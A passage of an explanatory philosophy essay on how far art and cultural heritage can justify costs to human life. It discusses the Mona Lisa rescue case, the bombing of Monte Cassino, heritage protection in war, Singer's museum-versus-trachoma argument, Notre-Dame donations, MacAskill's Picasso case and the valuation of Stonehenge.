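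If people could still make art, the first new songs and stories would be worth a great deal to people who had no others, and within a few generations there might be plenty to enjoy. But nobody could restore the kind of value that Bradford describes. If people also lost the ability to make art, everyone who lived afterwards would be deprived of art.

Limited aggregation may now lead to a different answer. Each person would lose much more than an hour in a gallery, since music, stories and pictures are part of almost every day of many people's lives. Voorhoeve's test is whether someone could permissibly refuse to give up all of this for life to save a stranger. It isn't obvious that they could, but it isn't absurd either. If they could, the losses of billions of people can be added together and would surely outweigh one death; otherwise, no number of people would be enough.

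Walden's first premise still supports saving the visitor, because he holds that every person is worth more than all things. But the gap in his argument is wider here, because all the world's art gets its value from its relation to everyone who cares about it, now and in the future. Even if all those people together matter more than the art, it doesn't follow that one of them does. Bradford does not say how much irreplaceable art would be worth a life. The life and the art might even be on a par, in which case Paul could permissibly save either.

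The case for saving the visitor instead of the *Mona Lisa* is strong because it doesn't depend on any one theory. It can rest on limited aggregation, on the dignity of persons, or on the fact that the visitor would lose everything while the painting's admirers would lose one great work among many. When the choice is between one life and all art, the last reason no longer applies, and it is unclear whether limited aggregation still favors saving the person. Letting a stranger die to save all the world's art is therefore not an obvious mistake, although killing the stranger for the same purpose might still be wrong.

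## How much money and risk to life art and heritage can justify

A government or donor may fund art with money that could have made many people slightly safer, and a general may put soldiers at risk to spare a church. These choices are much more common than the one Paul faced at the Louvre, since hardly anyone has to choose between a painting and a person in the same burning building.

### Museums and unknown victims

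Economists speak of statistical lives when spending will save some people but nobody knows in advance which ones. An identified life belongs to a particular person, such as the unconscious visitor at the Louvre. Many people would always save the visitor before the *Mona Lisa* but are glad that their taxes pay for museums, which seems inconsistent because the same money could pay for ambulances.

Suppose a city of a million people can either build a museum or repair its roads, and the repairs would cut every resident's risk of dying by one in a million, saving one life on average. Driving a few hundred miles carries about the same risk, and plenty of people drive that far to see an exhibition. If every resident prefers the museum to slightly safer roads, building it gives them all what they want. Without rescue, the unconscious visitor would face almost certain death, so nobody could offer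 them a similar trade-off. A person can therefore consistently support building the museum and still save the visitor.

A critic might reply that somebody will probably die because the roads aren't repaired. Suppose a sealed envelope contains this person's name. If the councillors opened it and read "Maria Lopez", most of them would want to repair the roads, and it seems odd that leaving it sealed could make it acceptable to let her die. But until someone opens it, Maria has the same reason as everybody else to choose the museum.

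That answer works only if the people who run the risk get something they want in return. If all the dangerous roads are in a poor district whose residents never visit museums, those residents have a good complaint. The total risk matters too. A resident might accept one such risk for a museum but not a thousand a year for everything else the council would like to buy, because together they would amount to a one in a thousand chance of death each year.

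### Eisenhower's order and Monte Cassino

In war, the risks are much larger and often fall on people who get nothing in return. The American Fifth Army suffered 16,000 casualties in Italy between early November and late December 1943 (Bradsher and Naylor, 2014, *General Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Protection of Cultural Property*). On 29 December, General Eisenhower, the Allied commander-in-chief there, sent all commanders a letter about historical monuments.

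In instructions quoted in Hansard (1944), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Eisenhower told commanders to respect monuments as far as war allowed. But if they had to choose between a famous building and their own men, "our men's lives count infinitely more and the buildings must go". He added that the choice was not always so clear-cut, and complained that people sometimes spoke of military necessity when they meant military or even personal convenience.

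Taken literally, "infinitely more" gives soldiers' lives lexical priority, so that even the slightest reduction in a soldier's risk would justify destroying any building. Eisenhower's warning about convenience suggests that he didn't mean this, since even a convenience like sleeping in a palace instead of a muddy field probably makes soldiers a little safer.

The first major test of the order, according to the writer Robert Edsel (2014), came less than seven weeks later at the medieval abbey of Monte Cassino. The abbey stood on a hill in the Gustav Line, the German defences on the way to Rome. An American attack failed in January. Time quoted a war correspondent who said he had seen 800 Americans go out and 24 come back, because the Germans could see every move they made. Allied commanders believed the Germans were using the abbey as an observation post, and on 15 February more than 200 bombers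 destroyed it.

As Edsel notes, there were no German troops in the abbey. The National WWII Museum gives an estimate of 115 refugees killed inside, while The American, a magazine published in Rome, puts the number at 230. The bombing did little to help the attackers. Indian troops failed to take the position afterwards, and another attack failed in March after some 500 bombers had flattened the town below. Polish soldiers reached the ruins on 18 May.

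Even if lives matter more than buildings, whether to bomb the abbey depended partly on how likely it was that the Germans were using it. Suppose the bombing would save 300 soldiers if they were and none if they weren't, and would kill 115 refugees either way. If the commanders were 60 per cent sure that the Germans were there, bombing would save 180 soldiers on average, more than the number of refugees it would kill. If they were only 30 per cent sure, it would save 90, fewer than the number of refugees killed. Even if the abbey were worth nothing, the commanders would need to be at least 38 per cent sure to justify bombing it.

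The value of the abbey raises this threshold. If its loss were as bad as the deaths of 50 people, the commanders would need to be 55 per cent sure. So giving the building some weight matters when the evidence is middling, and makes no difference when the evidence is very strong or very weak. (The calculation counts soldiers and refugees equally, though many people think an army should take more care to avoid killing civilians than to avoid losing its own men.)

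General Ira Eaker, who commanded the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean, later told American Heritage that it didn't matter whether the Germans were inside the abbey. They had fortified the mountain around it, and he thought no serious attack on the mountain could have avoided severe damage to the building. This is a better defence than the mistaken belief about the observation post, but it doesn't explain the scale of the raid. *Freyberg blamed for Cassino*, a 1984 newspaper report, says that General Freyberg had asked for only 36 fighter-bombers and that nobody has explained the increase. *Famous Benedictine Abbey Falls to Allies*, from WW2 Days, reports that the British general Harold Alexander later admitted the destruction was necessary more for the attackers' morale than for material reasons. Better morale may save lives, but destroying the abbey for morale comes close to destroying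 it for convenience, which Eisenhower had warned about.

Protecting a building can also make it more dangerous. Hassner's *War and Religious Heritage* quotes a complaint that the orders not to fire on the abbey had enormously increased its value to the enemy. If an army will never fire on churches, its opponents have a reason to put observers in them, so its own soldiers have reason to suspect that observers are there.

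### Are protecting people and protecting heritage one task?

Some defenders of heritage deny that anyone has to choose between people and heritage. Thomas Weiss and Nina Connelly proposed that states use military force to protect heritage, as they may already do to stop mass killing. They argued that protecting people and protecting heritage are inseparable, because people need culture to live, as they need air and water. Irina Bokova, a former head of UNESCO, the United Nations body for culture, also called the two inseparable.

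Matthes (2018), in *Saving Lives or Saving Stones?*, considers four things this claim could mean. One is that the destruction of heritage is evidence of violence against people. Matthes replies that, if so, protecting buildings would be like treating a symptom, and rescuers should go straight to the people in danger.

The claim could also mean that destroying heritage leads to killing. Even if it does, protecting buildings is too late to prevent mass killing that has already begun. Hundreds of thousands of people had already died in Syria when campaigners were calling for the protection of its ancient sites.

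Protecting heritage might happen to save lives, for example by winning the cooperation of local people or by keeping looted antiquities out of terrorists' hands. If so, this could justify spending on heritage, but the justification might have nothing to do with why anyone values heritage. Matthes points out that conserving wildlife could have the same strategic use.

The last possibility is that destroying a people's heritage is itself part of killing them. Matthes finds this the hardest to establish, because genocide and the destruction of buildings can each happen without the other. He accepts that eradicating a culture can be terrible even if nobody dies, and gives the example of the residential schools that took indigenous children in the United States and Canada from their families. But anyone who protects heritage for this reason has to put the living members of the culture first. The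 ruins of ancient Palmyra drew international attention, but little of it went to the modern town next to them, whose residents included families that French colonists had moved out of the ruins in the 1930s.

In *Conflict and Cultural Heritage* (2019), the philosophers Helen Frowe and Derek Matravers point out a statistical mistake in one common version of the argument that protecting heritage protects lives. Even if attacks on heritage come before every genocide, most such attacks may not lead to one. Suppose ten genocides all began with attacks on heritage, but 490 other campaigns of destruction led to no genocide. Then only 2 per cent of such campaigns lead to genocide. Protesters in South Africa, for instance, defaced statues of Cecil Rhodes, and no mass violence against white South Africans followed. Anyone making the argument would also have to show that defending the buildings stops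 the killing, and Frowe and Matravers say that failing to capture a library doesn't lead perpetrators to call off a genocide.

Heritage and lives conflict under existing law. A 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention, the main treaty on cultural property in war, forbids armies from using certain specially protected sites or their surroundings to support military action. Soldiers who would have used such a site for its cover or its view must fight from a worse position. If the battle moves closer to a town as a result, civilians are in more danger too. The rule may still be a good one, but it puts heritage above some people's safety.

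In *Stones and Lives* (2024), Frowe and Matravers argue that heritage has no special moral status and is one of many goods that make people's lives go well. People routinely trade such goods off against each other. Under any law or policy on heritage in war, soldiers will therefore have to choose between heritage and other goods, including lives. A treaty can forbid an army to put guns beside a temple, but a commander still has to judge how much danger protecting the temple justifies. If Frowe and Matravers are right, the commander can make this judgment much as a council weighs roads against museums, though with far less time and worse information.

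### Killing and endangering people for heritage

Weiss and Connelly's proposal would sometimes require soldiers to kill people who are attacking a monument. Frowe and Matravers object that it assumes what it has to prove. Someone who threatens an innocent person's life can lose the right not to be killed, but it doesn't follow that someone who threatens a temple does too. Some goods matter a great deal without justifying violence. For example, a worker whose boss unfairly dismisses him may lose his income and much of his self-respect, but he still may not attack her to keep his job.

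Pointing to people who have died for art doesn't help either. As with Nicolson and his sons, being willing to die for something doesn't give anyone the right to sacrifice others for it. People also die willingly for worthless causes, so their willingness doesn't prove that the cause is good.

Frowe and Matravers accept that it might be permissible to kill someone who was going through a gallery destroying every picture, if that were the only way to stop her. But it might also be permissible to kill someone who was destroying every car she came across, so the explanation may be that people have an interest in law and order, not that paintings are worth a life. The comparison is a good one, but art could still count for something extra. For example, someone could think that the police may shoot after ten paintings have been destroyed, but only after ten thousand cars.

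Harming bystanders is harder to justify than harming attackers. Frowe and Matravers argue that if heritage can outweigh the life of someone attacking it, then a larger amount of heritage could in principle outweigh the life of someone who merely lives nearby. Anyone who wants to send soldiers to defend monuments has to accept this, because fighting in towns nearly always endangers residents. The residents may not care about the monument. Everyone ought to recognise the value of a stranger's life, but it is much less clear that everyone has to value a particular temple. Residents who agree to run the risk can't agree on behalf of other residents or children.

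David Naylor made the same complaint more bluntly in a wartime letter that Time quoted. He asked whether any of the gentlemen so concerned about the monuments of Rome had an only son to sacrifice for St Peter's. If not, he asked them to be less eager to offer his.

Consent can sometimes remove the objection to risking lives for heritage. Hugo Slim, in *Choosing between Human Life and Cultural Heritage in War*, holds that human life should always come first in an extreme case, because living people can renew a culture, but he would let individuals stay with their heritage if they wish. Soldiers are an intermediate case. A volunteer who joins an army known for protecting monuments has agreed to some extra danger, but many of Eisenhower's men were conscripts.

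*Risking Civilian Lives to Avoid Harm to Cultural Heritage?* (Bülow, 2020) examines how much danger a commander may impose on civilians who haven't agreed to it. In the paper's example, a commander can send troops past an isolated heritage site or past an inhabited area, with the same chance of military success. Depending on the route, either the site or the civilians will be at substantial risk if the enemy opens fire.

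The philosopher Janna Thompson thinks commanders should sometimes be ready to risk lives to protect heritage. In her view, respect for human life requires protecting the things that make life worth living, not only "mere life". She blames the destruction of Monte Cassino on the belief that lives are infinitely more precious than buildings. Bülow accepts her account of why heritage matters, but thinks she hasn't shown that it overrides civilians' rights.

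Bülow applies Voorhoeve's test, which the visitors to the *Mona Lisa* failed, and finds that would-be visitors to a heritage site also fail it when a stranger faces a high risk of death. He concludes that a commander may not impose high or fairly high risks on civilians for the sake of the site unless the civilians consent.

Very small risks may be different, because a person's claim not to bear a risk weakens as the risk shrinks. Exposing ten civilians to a one in ten chance of dying causes one death on average, as does exposing a million civilians to a one in a million chance. On Bülow's view, the commander may not impose the first risk to save a site but might be justified in imposing the second. Similar reasoning permits the city to build its museum, and it has the same limit, since a hundred thousand such decisions about the same million people would give each of them nearly a one in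 ten chance of dying. A commander should therefore judge the total risk a campaign imposes on each person, not just the risk from each order.

Bülow also explains why the number of deaths isn't all that matters. In an example he adapts from Saba Bazargan-Forward, one plan will probably seriously harm a hundred people who all accepted the risk and expected to benefit. Another plan has the same benefits and will probably harm only fifty, but it shifts the risk to people who never agreed to it and gain nothing from the plan. Bülow thinks the first plan is better. In peacetime, people who run the risks of traffic or public works usually share the benefits, while civilians in a war zone rarely do.

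### A museum wing or a thousand people's sight

The philosopher Peter Singer argued against giving to museums in a *New York Times* column in August 2013. The Forward's *How Many Lives Is a Da Vinci Masterpiece Worth?* describes his example of a donor who can help pay for a new wing of an art museum or help prevent trachoma, a treatable infection that causes blindness.

In Singer's figures, the wing costs 50 million dollars, and a million people a year will enjoy it for 50 years. A gift of 100,000 dollars pays for one five-hundredth of the wing, or 100,000 visits. At 100 dollars a person, the same gift could save 1,000 people from 15 years of blindness. The donor is choosing between 100 visits to the wing and 15 years of one person's sight. Since 15 years is about 5,500 days, the wing is the better cause only if seeing it is worth at least 55 days of sight to the average visitor.

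Singer supported his conclusion with a story about a demon who randomly picks one in every hundred visitors to the new wing and blinds them for 15 years. Nobody sensible would go in, and Singer thought people would also stay away if the demon blinded only one visitor in a thousand. The story avoids much of the dispute about adding up small benefits to different people, because each visitor compares their own risk with their own pleasure. The city's residents accepted the same kind of trade-off when they chose the museum over safer roads, but their risk was at least a thousand times smaller.

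The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg told The Forward that a utilitarian could reach the opposite conclusion by adding up the benefits to everyone who sees great paintings, much as in the *Mona Lisa* calculation. That argument may work for a whole collection, but a wing adds much less because visitors would still have the rest of the museum.

Elissa Strauss, who wrote the article, objects that Singer ignores how art can make people more generous. On Singer's figures, each dollar given to the wing pays for one visit, so a gift to the wing would do as much to prevent blindness as a direct gift if each visit led the visitor to give one extra dollar to prevent trachoma. But she gives no evidence that museum visits have even this small effect, and a donor who cares about blindness can give the dollar directly now.

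Another common reply is that if everyone followed Singer's advice, there would be no art. Diminishing value partly answers this, because he compares uses of the next 100,000 dollars, not of everything people spend on art. As museums lost donors, each remaining dollar would do more good, and the cheapest ways to prevent blindness would run out. At some point, giving to art would be as good as giving to health.

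But that point could be a long way off. Suppose a visit to the wing is worth half a day of sight. Preventing trachoma is then 110 times better than paying for the wing. If the value of art is logarithmic in spending, and blindness stays equally cheap to prevent, donors would have to cut spending on art by about 99 per cent before the next dollar to art did as much good as the next dollar to preventing trachoma. Some art would still be funded, and people would go on writing songs without any donations. Diminishing marginal value is therefore a poor defence of a rich museum's fiftieth gallery, but a better one of giving a few thousand dollars to record the songs of a dying language, since that pays for the first units of something instead of the last.

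### Special ties and the duty to help

Fire badly damaged Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, and within days donors pledged nearly a billion euros. In a column that month, Singer and the philosopher Michael Plant asked how many lives the cathedral was worth. They argued that the money would do far more good if donors gave it to charities that help the world's poorest people cheaply and effectively.

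Matthes cites an estimate that 100 million dollars spent on preventing malaria could save more than 33,000 lives, or about one life for every 3,000 dollars. The argument for spending money this way instead of on Notre-Dame is strongest for the last part of the donations. When the cathedral reopened in December 2024, about 140 million of the 846 million euros donated remained for further repairs. Even counting a euro as only a dollar, that sum could have saved more than 46,000 people at the rate Matthes cites. The French state also owns the cathedral and would probably have rebuilt it without donations, so some donations may only have saved taxpayers money.

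Many of the donors were French or Catholic and felt that the cathedral was theirs. These ties help explain the gifts, and some of the donors would not have given the money to malaria prevention anyway. The ties can also justify a gift if people may sometimes favour what is close to them, as most believe they may with their own children. But they justify the last 140 million euros less convincingly than the first, because loyalty to a cathedral does not require overpaying for its roof.

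How far people may follow their own attachments depends on how much they owe to strangers. Singer has defended both a demanding principle and a weaker one, on which people must save lives only when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Matthes points out that the weaker principle wouldn't obviously rule out spending on heritage, because heritage arguably has some moral significance. He also thinks that critics who object to protecting heritage in wartime because the money could save lives have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to all spending on art.

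Frowe and Matravers, in *Compensation for Damaged Heritage*, a chapter of their 2024 book, propose that people may spend what they like on heritage once they have met their duties to help others. They are stricter about governments, holding that a state that did not cause the damage should not use its citizens' money to compensate for another country's ruined heritage, because this wouldn't count towards what those citizens owe to people in need. But an army that wrongly destroyed the heritage may have to pay for it, even if the money would do more good if spent on reducing poverty.

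The main question is how large the duty to help is. The Jewish text scholar Ruby Namdar told The Forward that he preferred the tradition of giving away 10 per cent of one's income, partly because people can live up to it. Under that rule, someone who earns 80,000 dollars gives 8,000 to people in need and can then support the opera with a clear conscience. Singer would ask why the duty should stop at 8,000 dollars when the next 3,000 could save another life. A fixed share is easier to follow, but it needs some justification besides being convenient for the giver.

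### The Picasso in the burning house

William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time, took this reasoning much further in a 2015 debate. He argued that someone who could save either a child or a Picasso from a burning house should save the Picasso, because they could sell it and buy mosquito nets that would save many more children.

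The value of art hardly matters here, because the painting serves only as a source of money, and cash would do just as well. If the painting sells for three million dollars, and 3,000 dollars saves a life, the rescuer can use the money to save a thousand children instead of one. Someone who thinks that no painting is worth a life can't reject the argument for that reason, because it compares one child's life with the lives of a thousand others.

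Limited aggregation doesn't clearly favour the child in the house either, since malaria is as bad for a child as fire. If a net costs five dollars, it takes 600 nets to save one life, so each net has a one in 600 chance of saving a child. If the strength of a claim depends on the size of the risk, as Bülow suggests, the child in the fire has a far stronger claim than any single child who might get a net. But if what matters is how many children survive, the rescuer should take the painting. The children without nets also haven't accepted their risk in return for a benefit, as the city's residents did, because they get nothing from the rescue.

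Another objection appeals to the rescuer's integrity. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that utilitarianism can cut people off from the commitments that make their lives their own, because it treats them as channels for producing the best results. A person who walks past a screaming child to fetch an asset may have damaged something in themselves that they need to be kind or trustworthy. That harm matters, and would perhaps be large if everyone reasoned this way at fires, but it seems unlikely that one rescuer's character is worth more than a thousand children.

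The painting would usually belong to someone else, so the rescuer would have no right to sell it. MacAskill's example is more useful as advice to a person who owns a Picasso. The owner can sell it to buy the nets without leaving anyone in a fire, and the painting will still exist.

### What a valuation of Stonehenge means

Governments sometimes compare heritage with lives by giving both a monetary value. Highways England, the company that then ran England's main roads, planned to put the A303 into a tunnel where it passes Stonehenge. To estimate the benefit to heritage, it commissioned a survey that asked people how much they would pay to have the road removed from the landscape. A 2019 report by the National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, gave the resulting value as £955 million in 2010 prices, most of the scheme's estimated benefit. The government cancelled the tunnel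 in 2024.

British transport officials valued preventing a death at about 1.6 million pounds in 2010 prices. Most of that figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 16 pounds to cut their own risk of death by one in 100,000, they would pay 1.6 million pounds in total, and on average one fewer of them would die.

Dividing 955 million by 1.6 million gives about 600. This does not mean that Stonehenge is worth 600 lives, because the survey was about moving a road, and the stones would have stayed in place either way. The figure for preventing a death is also not a price at which anyone would agree to die, or at which the government could fairly let 600 known people die.

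The quotient makes more sense as a statement about small risks. Spread over 60 million people, 955 million pounds is about 16 pounds each, which is what a person in the example would pay to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together, the two official figures therefore imply that the average person values removing the road about as much as a one-time reduction in risk of that size. Some people refuse to put a price on either good, but many would find this comparison much less shocking than one between a monument and 600 deaths.

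Even this reading depends on the quality of the survey. People might offer about as much for half a tunnel as for a whole one, as in the survey about birds and oil ponds. They may have been expressing support for Stonehenge rather than stating what they would pay.

The quotient also doesn't show how many lives the tunnel money could have saved elsewhere. To find that, an official has to divide the tunnel's cost, not its benefit, by the cost of saving a life in the best alternative use of the money. If the tunnel cost 1.7 billion pounds and the health service could save a life for every extra 500,000 pounds, building the tunnel would mean giving up the chance to save 3,400 people. If the cheapest remaining way to save a life cost five million pounds, the number would be 340, even if the public were just as attached to Stonehenge.
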